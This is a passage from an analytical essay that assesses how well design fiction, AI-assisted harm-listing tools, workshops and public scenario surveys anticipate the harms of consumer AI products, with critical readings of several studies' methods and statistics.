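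Demand for forecasts comes from people who build technology. Pang and Reinecke (2023), in *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, argue that developers can reduce harm by reasonably anticipating it before release. They list design fiction among the available methods but warn that it may exaggerate and is hard to evaluate. Their group had interviewed 20 computer science researchers, none of whom routinely used this kind of method. Busy engineers will probably want to know how often a method has been right before spending a week on it.

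### Collingridge's dilemma

The best argument for trying to foresee harms early is the dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. By the time a technology's makers know its effects, other people have built their lives and businesses around it, and changing it is expensive. Bramble's designers could drop the evening note from a sketch in a minute, but removing it after launch would affect 200,000 households, many of which bought the speaker for the note.

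The dilemma shows why early knowledge would be valuable, but not that fiction supplies any. It even gives a reason to doubt that it does, because fiction has the most influence when its writers know the least. The bus driver in the Bramble workshop couldn't have known that the note would come from a summary of the day's talk, and the engineers might not have known either at the sketching stage. Pang and Reinecke argue more generally that harms are hard to anticipate without seeing a technology in real use.

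The dilemma also applies less well to consumer AI than to a motorway or a power station. A company can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight, so it can correct many mistakes after release, but it is harder to change a microphone in a toy already in children's bedrooms, or the habits of a son who has stopped phoning his mother. Early fiction is therefore most useful for hardware and habits, and a team can leave more of the software faults to later testing.

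In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues that technology assessors shouldn't try to solve the dilemma, and that those who look for the perfect moment to intervene wrongly believe they can control history. This is a reasonable warning about national plans for nanotechnology, but it seems too strong for a talking speaker, since letting Irena choose who gets her note doesn't require controlling history.

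### When "if" turns into "then"

Nordmann (2007) had already made a broader objection to speculation in *If and Then*, criticising ethicists who begin with "if this technology arrives" and end by discussing what everyone must do about it, as though it were on its way. One of his examples is a set of draft workshop minutes about devices that let completely paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later. According to the minutes, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020, assuming similar progress. The minutes contain no claim that the trend would continue, but no challenge to that assumption either.

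He also objects on practical grounds that ethical concern is scarce and people waste it on incredible futures. While ethicists worried about machines that read minds, doctors were already using deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes change a patient's movement and mood. His later paper adds the example of fracking, an old idea that surprised policymakers who assumed that the newest technologies would decide where energy came from. A Bramble team could make the same mistake by spending an afternoon on loneliness and never asking whether the battery overheats.

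Nordmann does not object to fiction itself. He likes improbable scenarios when people use them to think about what they want and don't mistake them for foresight. In his later paper, he also accepts one kind of preparation for the future. Firefighters train for a plane hitting a nuclear power station, and learner drivers are taught to expect a child to run after a ball. They can prepare because similar events have happened before. But he thinks nobody can anticipate a world that new technology has transformed, because the people in it will have changed too and may not share today's values.

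Most of Bramble's register falls on the acceptable side of this line. Old people hid their falls from their children long before talking speakers existed, and cheerful messages could always reassure the wrong person. The entry about lost phone calls is harder to place. In twenty years, families may consider an evening note a perfectly good sign of affection, which would make it unclear whether losing the calls had harmed anyone. A simple precaution is to record a precedent for each entry and mark the entries that have none. Pang and Reinecke similarly propose giving developers organised examples of past incidents to help them think of new ones.

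Guston replied to Nordmann in 2013 that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help to keep present injustices going. One of Nordmann's own examples was a 2006 claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years, because nobody could be sure they were impossible. Nordmann objected that a lack of certainty is a poor reason to take something seriously. He was right about the logic, but AI has advanced so fast since then that ignoring the possibility now looks like the worse mistake. Deciding which futures are incredible is also a kind of forecasting that can go wrong.

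### Why detail is persuasive

A story needs particulars, and every particular is another thing that can fail to happen. Suppose the Bramble entry about the untreated fall depends on five things. The company keeps the evening note, it builds the note from a summary, the summary drops brief remarks, families treat the note as enough, and nobody catches the problem in testing. Give each of these a chance of 0.7 and suppose they are independent:

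| Steps in the story | Chance that all of them happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.17 |

Each step sounds likely, but the whole story has only about a one-in-six chance of happening. If the steps aren't independent, that figure changes, but adding steps to a story can never make it more probable.

People often judge two events together to be likelier than one of them alone, an error the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982 they tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also be suspended. The average estimates (geometric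 means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Both events together can't be likelier than the suspension alone, but they make a better story because the invasion explains the suspension.

Anyone who ranks harms by how convincing the stories sound would first test the harms proposed by the team with the best writer. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but potentially very misleading as the main way to estimate how likely it is.

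A more charitable reading of the Istanbul result is that the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to the crisis that the first group had overlooked. Harm workshops are meant to find such routes. If the first group did overlook one, its estimate was too low, and the second group learned something from the story even though they overestimated its probability.

By the same arithmetic, a harm is more likely when several different stories could lead to it. Bramble might mishear an accent, keep a secret it shouldn't, or send the note to a relative who is on a plane. Suppose there are four such independent stories, each with a 0.17 chance of coming true. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.83⁴, or a little over a half. A story can therefore be a poor forecast of its own events and still describe a kind of harm that will probably occur.

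Teams can reduce the fallacy by asking for counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible. When other students estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate was 25%. It dropped to 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. After the storytelling, Bramble's organisers could ask how many of 1,000 households would have a user who falls, then how many would have one who falls and tells Bramble, and so on through the story. The answers might still be bad guesses, but they would be less likely to contradict each other.

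### The pull of dystopia

Genre may determine which harms people think of. Baumer and colleagues compare two versions of the same invention, a rotating space station with artificial gravity. Jeff Bezos, presenting it for his space company Blue Origin in 2019, described it as "Maui on its best day all year long". In the film *Elysium*, the rich live on the station with miraculous medicine while everyone else stays on a ruined Earth. Baumer and colleagues expect fictions for investors to be cheerful and films to be more nuanced or darker. In *Vapourworlds and Design Fiction*, Coulton and Lindley (2017) likewise use the makers' intentions to distinguish design fiction from "vapourworlds", which also build imaginary worlds to show off future technology.

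Design fiction borrows heavily from film, as Lindley and Coulton acknowledge, and one popular exercise is named after *Black Mirror*. An invented reviewer in Baumer and colleagues' paper complains about "doom-and-gloom scenarios", which suggests that the complaint is familiar. The plot may matter more than the gloom. A good dystopian story has a victim, a turning point and often someone to blame. Plenty of real harms have none of these, such as a subscription that is slightly too hard to cancel, or a thousand people who each get a mildly wrong answer about their tax. Participants trying to write a good episode will probably leave such harms out.

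Some evidence favours pessimism. Jamais Cascio, a futurist at the Institute for the Future, reviewed a forecast he had written in 2010 about international power over the next decade. The gloomier parts, including a decline in the legitimacy of states, had held up best. His biggest error was assuming that governments would act together on climate change. But this is a single forecast, judged by the person who wrote it, and it was about world politics rather than consumer products. Cascio also warns against assuming that everything will get worse. Even if pessimists are usually right that something will go wrong, they may not predict which failure will occur.

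A team can check for genre bias fairly easily by asking for a second set of stories in other forms, such as Irena's electricity bill, a complaint to customer services or an account of a boring Tuesday. These would be too mundane for an episode of *Black Mirror*, but they might bring out harms that the first set missed.

### How accurate a list has to be

Cascio thinks a forecast only needs to be "usefully wrong", meaning that it gives readers new ideas about what could happen even if the details are mistaken. For a company choosing tests, it's possible to say roughly how wrong is still useful. A test is worth running if

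chance of the harm × cost of the harm × chance that the test leads to a fix > cost of the test

Suppose the test for false reassurance costs $2,000, the harm would cost $400,000, and the test leads to a fix half the time. The test pays for itself if the harm has more than a 1% chance of occurring. The five-step story, at 17%, is far above this threshold, and would still be worth testing at 5%. The team only needs to know whether the probability is above 1%. But if the harm is not on the list, nobody will test for it. For this purpose, coverage matters more than exact probabilities, and the team can accept fairly low precision.

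This is the best reply to people who say fiction can't forecast, but it works only for short lists. Testing 30 entries at $2,000 each costs $60,000. A language model can produce 1,000 possible harms in an afternoon, and testing them all would cost $2 million. A company with a list that long has to rank the entries by estimating their relative likelihood and severity. The arguments about detail and genre then matter a great deal, because a vivid story can lead the company to test a rarer harm and skip a duller, more common one.

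Design fiction should be best at predicting kinds of harm, because participants know a lot about how parents, children, landlords and patients treat one another, and many different routes can lead to the same kind of harm. It should be worse at predicting mechanisms, which depend on technical details that often don't exist when people write the stories. It should be worst at predicting frequency, because a story follows one person through one day and doesn't show how many other households had a similar day. If a team's register did rank its harms correctly by frequency, the team probably drew on other sources as well.

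## Experiments comparing tools that help people list harms

To test whether a story helps people think of harms they would otherwise have missed, researchers can give the story to some people and not to others. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 45 volunteers, most of whom had technical backgrounds.

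### Stories about health apps

Language models wrote the stories. The researchers collected 38 ideas for consumer health products, such as an app that estimates heart rate from a phone's camera. For each idea, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote ten scenarios, each specifying the user, the person affected, the setting, a benefit, a potential harm and how things would go wrong. A model then acted out each scenario turn by turn. It played all the characters and kept track of their surroundings, so when a doctor opened a screen, it generated what the screen showed. Finally, a model condensed the log into five sentences.

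In one story, a construction worker called Miguel Garcia goes for his annual check-up. A system called DeepHeart rates him at high risk of diabetes because he takes few steps and has a raised resting heart rate. He explains that his job is strenuous but doesn't involve much walking. His doctor trusts the software, orders unnecessary tests and refers him to a nutritionist.

The acted scenario already contained the harm, so people only had to work out how it would unfold. In this experiment, participants had to think of harms themselves. After a tutorial, they filled in part of a model card, a standard document describing an AI system's purpose and limits, by listing at least two good uses and two bad ones. Fifteen people did this without further preparation. Another fifteen first read two stories about the same product, one where it helped and one where it did harm. The remaining fifteen first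 spent about 15 minutes discussing such stories online with language models playing a moderator and two experts. Two coders then sorted the harms into types.

| | No stories | Stories only | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms listed | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share about well-being, lost services or privacy | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Shannon entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |

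Only the group that both read and discussed the stories gave answers covering all 17 types of harm. Reading the stories without the discussion raised the number from seven to ten. The paper's abstract states more broadly that people who engaged with stories spread their answers across all 17 types. It also states that 79.1% of the others' answers concerned privacy and well-being, but that figure includes a third category, lost services or benefits. Privacy and well-being alone make up 55%.

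Shannon entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each type. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same entropy. By this measure, the three groups used about 5, 8 and 13 types.

The evidence for this large difference between the groups is weaker than it looks. Seven of the 17 types in the discussion group appeared in only one or two answers each, so a single imaginative participant could have added several. The coders' agreement was modest (kappa of 0.44). Zhao and colleagues report a *t* statistic of 686 for the difference between the first and last groups, which is implausible for 30 people and probably comes from treating thousands of computer-generated resamples as new participants.

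The discussion prompts raised bias and misuse, so they may also have supplied some of the answers. Other answers came from memory. Participants in the storytelling condition mentioned sexual deepfakes and hiring software biased against women, two well-known problems that have little to do with a health app.

Stories can also help by motivating people to look for harms. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with practitioners who mostly had no special interest in responsible AI (RAI). The researchers used a language model to write "sticky stories", which were meant to be severe and surprising. In one, maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps delaying its repairs until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside. In a study with 29 practitioners, readers of sticky stories spent ten times as long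 looking for harms as readers of ordinary stories, and found five times as many new categories of harm.

This suggests that many people who list few harms could list more if they tried. But judges rated 78% of the sticky stories as surprising, compared with 35% of the ordinary ones. A team that chose its tests from the sticky stories could therefore easily favour rare harms, as it could with any vivid story.

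### Matching a product to past incidents

A team can also start from past incidents. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that takes the description of a new product and searches for incidents its makers should know about. The system draws on 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where people announce new products.

GPT-4o gives every product and incident eight labels, including its technology, its field and its intended users. RiskLens then scores each pair:

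relevance = σ(Σ *βᵢmᵢ* + *β*ₜ × text similarity + *b*)

Each *mᵢ* is 1 if the product and the incident share label *i* and 0 if they don't. The weights *β* determine how much each match counts, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A shared technology counts most (1.18), then a shared field (1.06), and a shared way of interacting, such as voice, counts least (0.49). Tang and colleagues set the weights by having GPT-4o rate the relevance of 50,000 pairs and training the formula to reproduce its ratings. Users see the five highest-scoring incidents, each with a generated scenario of how something similar could happen with their product.

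The researchers compared RiskLens with a simpler program that ranks incidents only by how closely their wording resembles the product's description. They compared the two programs' top-five lists, position by position, for 50 products that they hadn't used in training. GPT-4o, which wasn't told which program had picked each incident, judged RiskLens's choice more relevant in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For the email marketing tool Selzy, for example, RiskLens picked a report of researchers using ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. The simpler program picked an incident in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a user.

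RiskLens's choice is obviously better in that case, but the overall win rate is partly circular. GPT-4o wrote the labels, supplied the training ratings and judged the results, and RiskLens, unlike its rival, had been trained to match GPT-4o's ratings. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them (kappa of 0.71). GPT-4o's judgments are therefore unlikely to have been unusual, although outside judges would have been more convincing.

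Tang and colleagues also tested whether the matching would still work on newer products. They applied the version trained on data up to October 2024 to 150 products from the next twenty months. It won 128 of the 150 comparisons (85.3%), even though the market had changed a great deal. Autonomous agents, for example, had grown from 1% of products to 18%.

This twenty-month holdout doesn't test prediction, because GPT-4o was still judging which incident looked more relevant, and nobody checked whether any of the 150 products went on to harm anyone. RiskLens would get the same credit for the Selzy match whether or not scammers ever used Selzy.

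The researchers also watched 21 people use RiskLens. All were familiar with AI, and most were graduate students or researchers. Each person drew a plan for assessing a product's risks, explored the incidents and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities the survey asked about, including clarity and completeness. The study had no control group, as Tang and colleagues point out, so an hour of thinking without RiskLens might have raised the ratings as much.

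Participants complained that they didn't know which safeguards a product already had, which country's laws applied or whether vulnerable people would use it. The researchers added 13 labels based on these comments and retrained the system, which then beat the simpler program in 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%). This result can't be compared directly with the earlier 86.2%, because the researchers had also given the judge new criteria based on the same comments.

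### Longer lists from earlier tools

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) presented Farsight, a tool that runs alongside the software in which people write instructions for a language model. It shows both related news reports from the AI Incident Database and possible uses, affected people and harms, which a model generates and the user can edit.

The 42 participants came from Google and had experience prompting language models. They first listed the harms an email summariser could cause, without help. For the next product, a detector of toxic comments, each participant used one of three tools: Farsight, a cut-down version of Farsight, or a guide that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling questions with a published list of harm types. They then listed harms for an article summariser, again without help. Finally, 28 of them tried a second tool on a maths tutor, so that the researchers could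 compare how the same person did with the guide and with a version of Farsight.

People listed about four more harms with Farsight than with the guide. This partly measures how many suggestions they accepted, because harms written by the model counted if the participant kept them. The unaided tasks are a better test of whether people learned anything. Those who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on the second unaided task than on the first, and those who had used the cut-down version listed 3.0 more. The number barely changed for those who had used the guide (−0.14). Many participants also went from thinking mostly about how the software could fail to starting more often with who would use it and what for.

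Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom had co-written the paper, then rated all 989 harms without knowing which tool each had come from. Their ratings of likelihood and severity did not differ significantly between Farsight and the guide, and Wang and colleagues took this to mean that quality had stayed the same. But the raters barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant had suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale. Because the ratings were so noisy and each comparison had only 14 people, Wang and colleagues could easily have missed a real drop in quality.

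Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) had tried a more systematic method in *AHA!* ("Anticipating Harms of AI"). They made a grid for each of five AI systems, including ones for hiring and diagnosing disease, with groups of people as rows and kinds of failure as columns. Each cell became an unfinished story, such as one about a job applicant whom the system wrongly rejects, ending with "you may be harmed because". Because each story already specifies the failure, AHA! helps people foresee the consequences of a failure, but not which failures will occur.

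Ninety-eight crowd workers and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, completed the stories. They produced 4,113 answers, only 7% of which were nonsense or not really harms. For the hiring system, the crowd named an average of 11.1 types of harm for each group of people, GPT-3 named 10.9, and the two together named 13.6. The combination also did best for the other four systems. Buçinca and colleagues present this as a benefit of mixing people and models, but the combined list has twice as many answers, and a second batch of crowd workers would probably have added some types too. A better reason for mixing them is that the crowd wrote more about legal trouble and damaged reputations, while GPT-3 wrote more about poor service and lost opportunities.

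Nine responsible AI professionals reviewed the results. Several found harms they thought they would have missed, but they also warned that AHA! replaces the work of thinking up harms with that of reading through them.

### AI help in group workshops

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested AI help for groups in ten workshops with 54 people. Six workshops were about a companion chatbot called Salieri, and four were about software for allocating donor kidneys. Half the groups in each set had an AI tool that could give hints, sort ideas and look up related incidents. Paid raters who worked in law or AI engineering then scored the results.

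| Risks only | Chatbot, no AI help | Chatbot, AI help | Kidneys, no AI help | Kidneys, AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number listed | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.70 |
| Probability (1–7) | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.99 | 4.88 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.56 | 3.53 | 3.51 |

All three ratings were significantly higher with AI help for the chatbot, but none were for the kidney software. Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI is less useful where a problem needs deep expertise. The raters, who weren't recruited for any knowledge of transplants, may also have been unable to recognise good answers about the kidney software's risks. The chatbot result compares only three groups with three others, so one unusually good group could have had a large effect.

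The AI mostly suggested risks from the model's limits, while people thought more about slow effects on society. People who had AI help listing the chatbot's risks also felt less anxious about it and were more willing to recommend it to a friend (2.74 out of 5, against 1.97), even though their groups listed more risks. A company that uses such a tool should check that a long list isn't making its staff complacent.

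### Why none of these measures is accuracy

The number of harms on a list measures how much people produced. Extra entries can be worth testing for when the test takes little effort, even if most of those harms never happen. But a count doesn't distinguish four versions of one harm from four different harms, or harms that occur from harms that don't.

Variety reflects the range of harms people considered, which should help with coverage. But entropy gives higher scores to answers spread evenly across categories, and real harms may not be evenly spread. Suppose a health app harms 100 people in two years, and 80 of those cases involve well-being, lost services or privacy. The group that read no stories put 79% of its answers in those categories, so it would have matched this pattern most closely despite having the lowest entropy. The discussion group would still have had the best chance of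 naming the harms to the other 20 people.

Quality ratings show what the raters believed at the time. The raters in the workshop study agreed much more than the Farsight raters did (Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.71). But people who have read the same headlines can agree and all be wrong, and they may find a harm plausible mainly because they have heard of it. None of these experiments measured the accuracy of likelihood ratings, which could be done by keeping the ratings and counting, a few years later, how many of the harms rated likely had happened.

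### Hindsight leakage

Checking a list of harms against real events is harder when a language model helped write the list. In August 2020, British students protested against an algorithm that the government had used to predict their A-level grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. According to Buçinca and colleagues, 40% of students got lower grades than expected, and poorer students suffered most. If someone now asks a language model what could go wrong with a grading algorithm, the answer will probably include unfairness to poorer students. That isn't evidence of foresight, because the model's training text almost certainly included news reports of the protests. This problem is hindsight leakage, in which information about the outcome gets into a supposed prediction.

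Leakage comes from the design of tools and studies as well as from training text. Farsight, RiskLens and the workshop tool all retrieve past incidents on purpose, and Buçinca and colleagues based their five systems on real incidents. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* reports that language models with extra training on news stories about AI's negative impacts generate relevant and plausible impacts, as would be expected from that training. Drawing on past incidents is useful to a team that wants to avoid repeating a known failure, but a researcher can't count a remembered incident as a successful prediction.

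Telling a model to pretend that it is 2019 doesn't solve the problem, because text written since then has already shaped its answers. Removing the product's name doesn't help much either, since a description of a grading algorithm is enough to bring up the A-level story. People have the same difficulty in hindsight, but a list that someone wrote in 2019 shows what they thought at the time.

A dated test would avoid leakage by using only harms that happened after the model's training ended. Researchers would choose a model with a known training date, turn off its web search and remove all later incidents from any database it uses. They would then give the model descriptions of products released after that date, using only what the makers wrote at launch. They would save the model's list unedited, and scorers would compare it with the incidents from a fixed later period. The researchers would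 need to pick the products at random, because they may already know which ones caused harm.

Researchers could get results without waiting by testing an old model whose training ended by October 2024. RiskLens's collection has 346 incidents up to that month and 1,688 from the following twenty months, so the model could make predictions for the newer products and scorers could check them now. The scorers would have to link each incident to a particular product and leave out any that happened earlier but came to light late. An old model may also forecast worse than a current one, but researchers can test a current model fairly only by freezing its predictions before a product's release.

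Even in a dated test, a tool can score well by repeating known harms. Suppose the new products cause 15 kinds of harm, 10 of which had already appeared in incidents before the cutoff. A program that copied out the old kinds would get a coverage of 10/15, or 0.67, without foreseeing anything new. Scorers should therefore report coverage separately for the five new kinds. A tool that named two of them would score only 0.40 on that measure, but a search of old incidents could not have found either one.

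## Surveys in which the public writes or reads scenarios

Many of the people who tried out the harm-listing tools already worked with AI. A survey can reach hundreds of people who don't, and researchers who build its scenarios from real incidents can compare the answers with what happened. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) took this approach with 960 Americans in August 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. Their survey comes closest so far to comparing the failures people imagine with those on record.

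### A nut-free recipe in two formats

Li and colleagues had participants imagine a fictional chatbot called Waso so that opinions about ChatGPT wouldn't affect the answers. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios, two for each of 12 failure modes they had identified in an earlier analysis of reported incidents. Many scenarios are fictional versions of entries in the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC Repository, and others come from personal anecdotes. Eight people who had studied or published on responsible AI, most of them graduate students, checked whether each scenario fitted its failure mode. The researchers then reassigned two scenarios.

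Each participant read one scenario in one of two formats. The shorter format gives only the situation, while the longer one adds the failure. One of the scenarios is about a friend with a nut allergy:

| | Situation only | Situation and failure |
|---|---|---|
| What participants read | You are cooking for a friend who is allergic to nuts, and you ask Waso for nut-free recipes | The same, but Waso then suggests a recipe with a cereal that contains nuts and doesn't warn you |
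| First question | What could go wrong with the AI here? | None, because the failure is given |
| First rating | How likely is that in a real situation like this? | How likely is this, or something similar, to happen in the real world? |
| Second question | If it did go wrong, what could follow? | What could follow? |
| Second rating | How likely is that consequence, assuming the failure happens? | How likely is that consequence? |

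About 20 people answered each version of each scenario. Seventeen of those who read about the cereal said someone could be hurt. People who read only the request named similar harms. One participant had asked AI for recipes before but wouldn't do so for this friend, because "It could be life and death."

Another scenario has the same failure mode, poor commonsense reasoning. During a trivia quiz, Waso says that no African country's name begins with K. Here participants mostly named wasted time, false beliefs and loss of trust. Li and colleagues conclude that people connect harms with situations more than with particular failures. A design team could therefore describe an everyday situation to ordinary users before a product exists and expect sensible answers about the kinds of harm. It should expect to learn much less about what would cause the failures, since people can see that nuts are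 dangerous to this friend without knowing why a chatbot would suggest them.

### Failures that people rarely named

Roughly half the participants saw the shorter format and had to name a failure themselves. Poor or unsatisfactory output came up in 27.8% of their answers and hallucination, meaning false statements presented as facts, in 26.7%. They rarely named malicious use, such as fraud or fake sexual images, or problematic data use, such as training a model on people's writing without their consent, although both are common in reported incidents.

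Li and colleagues think people are most aware of failures they can see in a chatbot's answers. The 63 participants who didn't use generative AI named data problems more often than users did, and one of them said the technology "is built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism." About 93% of the sample had used generative AI, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey. The recruitment notice mentioned generative AI, which probably attracted people who already liked it. People in a more typical sample might have named data problems more often.

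Li and colleagues acknowledge that their study's design may partly explain the lack of answers about malicious use. Most of the scenarios cast the participant as the user, such as someone planning dinner for a friend, and people may not readily imagine themselves as the source of the harm.

The shorter format also makes some good answers look like omissions. In one scenario, the participant writes for a newspaper whose editor allows staff to use Waso. In the longer version, a colleague uses it to invent a fatal train accident. A participant who saw only the first part might reasonably have said that Waso would get a fact wrong, which is probably far more common than a reporter inventing an accident. Each person was asked for only one failure, so the percentages show what came to mind first, not what people would have left out of a longer list.

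When Li and colleagues described the failures, participants tended to rate those caused by users as the most likely. Everyone who read about students getting Waso to write their essays thought it very likely, but only one person thought it very likely that Waso would summarise an article as gibberish. People therefore recognised some failures as likely that they seldom thought of unprompted. This is only indirect evidence about malicious use, because the failures caused by users also include cheating at school and lawyers not checking their documents. But it suggests that workshop organisers should ask about misuse directly.

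### Comparing the answers with recorded harms

Li and colleagues also listed a real-world harm or two for each scenario. These came from the original incident or, where necessary, from the team's judgement of what was reasonably likely. They set them beside the consequences that at least 20% of participants had named in each format. A few of the scenarios show how much the format mattered:

| Situation and failure | Listed harm | Common answers without the failure | Common answers with the failure |
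|---|---|---|---|
| User looks for places to visit; Waso gives out a real person's contact details | Personal data disclosed | Wasted time; injury | Personal data disclosed |
| User asks for weekend plans; Waso mentions that the user hasn't travelled for months | No control over how one's data is used | Wasted time | No control over how one's data is used |
| Student researches a news event; Waso copies out a paywalled article | Loss of copyright | Punishment at college; false beliefs | Loss of money |
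| Lecturer suspects students of using AI; asks Waso to check their essays | Breach of ethics or norms | Punishment at college; loss of critical thinking | Punishment at college |

Participants' common answers included a listed harm in 19 of the 24 scenarios when they knew the failure, but missed the listed harms in at least nine when they didn't. The missed scenarios included all three about data use, which fits the finding that people seldom thought of data problems.

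The figure of 19/24, or 0.79, mostly measures how well participants worked out the consequences rather than the survey's coverage, because they had already been told what went wrong. The shorter format is a fairer test, and its figure is at most 15/24, or 0.63. Both figures count only matches in the kind of harm, and neither comes from an independent record, since the researchers supplied some of the harms themselves. Some participants may also have remembered the incidents from the news, because they happened before August 2025.

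The 24 scenarios also aren't a fair sample of what goes wrong. Li and colleagues spread them evenly over the failure modes, so a rare failure counts as much as a common one. Precision can't be calculated, because there is nothing to check most of the other consequences participants named against.

### When participants write the story

In other surveys, participants supply the situation as well as the harm. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) collected stories about personal chatbots. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) had already used the method to study AI in the news, and *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) later applied it to legal disputes. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used a series of shorter questions about an imaginary technology called Tech-X.

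| Subject | Participants | Task | How researchers sorted the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 119 EU residents: 35 news consumers, 41 content creators, 43 technology developers | Story set five years ahead about negative effects | Two researchers found themes in 30 stories; one then coded the rest |
| Personal chatbots | 106 Americans | Story set five years ahead about good or bad effects | Researchers found themes in the stories, then counted the stories containing each |
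| Any use of AI | 295 Americans | Short answers on benefits and harms of a use they chose | Three researchers coded about 80 people's answers; GPT-4 coded the rest |
| Legal disputes | 100 people: 25 citizens and 25 legal professionals each from the EU and the US | Story about a future with AI throughout the legal process | Researchers found themes in the stories |

The chatbot writers had to include a setting, characters and a plot, in about 300 words. They then explained why the effects in their story mattered to them. The task took an average of 45 minutes, against about seven for Li and colleagues' survey. Of the 106 stories, 44% described benefits to individuals and 38% described harms to individuals. Another 25% described harms to society, but only 5% described benefits to society. (A story could have more than one kind of effect.)

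Most of the harms in these stories didn't come from malfunctions. Characters lost their creativity, stopped thinking for themselves or forgot how to talk to other people. Some became dependent on a chatbot and cut off from everyone else. Others lost their jobs because a chatbot replaced them or because they had trusted one and handed in bad work. Other stories described privacy violations, misinformation and poor customer service.

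By contrast, participants in Li and colleagues' study mostly named bad output. The difference probably comes from the tasks. People asked what could go wrong with a single request think of a wrong answer, but a story set five years ahead lets them imagine habits forming and jobs disappearing. A team that wants to learn about both kinds of problem should use both tasks.

The chatbot stories also show the limits of dividing effects into good and bad. Several writers described chatbots as companions, coaches or therapists that helped people through hard times, a use that has since become one of the most contested. A register entry could therefore also start from a benefit the writers listed. For example, if a lonely character feels better after talking to a chatbot every night, someone should also ask what happens when she stops talking to her friends.

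In the news stories, the most common worry by far was poor-quality journalism, which appeared in nearly every one. Writers imagined inaccurate, biased and sensational articles, often the result of pressure on editors to publish quickly and cheaply. Job losses, fake political news and a more divided public also came up often. Some stories described characters dying by suicide after AI had damaged their mental health.

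None of the 119 news stories mentioned the environmental costs of AI. By the 3/*n* rule, probably no more than about 2.5% of similar writers would mention them when given the same task. But when Li and colleagues asked people for their general opinion of AI's impact, before showing them a scenario, 11.6% of the answers mentioned the environment. The surveys were conducted two years apart on different continents, so public awareness may have differed. The instructions probably mattered too, as Kieslich and colleagues suggest, because they told their writers to concentrate on the news.

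### How the instructions shape the harms

Before writing, the chatbot participants read in the instructions that chatbots can be inaccurate, process sensitive information, reflect common biases and misunderstand context. If a story featured an inaccurate answer or a privacy violation, the idea may have come from this list. The stories about lost skills are better evidence of what people could think of for themselves, since the list didn't include lost skills.

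In both surveys, Kieslich and colleagues paid a bonus for the best tenth of the stories and told writers that stories should be creative as well as plausible. This is a sensible way to get interesting stories, but it is poorly suited to forecasting because the most likely harms are often already well known, which gives a writer who wants the bonus a reason to avoid them.

Mun and colleagues asked about misuse more directly. Participants first thought of tasks for Tech-X, which resembled current AI, and for a much more capable version set five to ten years in the future. They picked the task they thought AI would change most, then described the harm if the AI failed at it and, in a separate question, the harm if someone misused it. Even participants who had imagined themselves as well-meaning users therefore had to consider malicious use. But because everyone was asked about misuse, the researchers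 can't tell how readily people would have thought of it on their own.

Mun and colleagues also asked participants what harm would follow if nobody ever developed AI for the chosen task. An incident database couldn't record such a harm, because no AI system would have caused it. Whether participants wanted the AI developed was more closely related to what they thought would happen without it than to what they thought would happen with it. The harms participants named included distrust of AI and of institutions, which the researchers regard as a useful addition to lists written by experts.

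Coding can lose some of these additions. Researchers drew categories from about the first quarter of the Tech-X answers, and GPT-4 sorted the rest into them. Its agreement with the human coders was moderate to substantial, but a harm that appeared only in the later answers had no category of its own. Li and colleagues started with existing lists of failures and harms and added categories as they read, such as punishment at school for using AI. Starting from a list based on incidents makes it easier to compare answers with recorded incidents, but it may encourage coders to fit unfamiliar ideas into familiar categories.

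### Differences between groups

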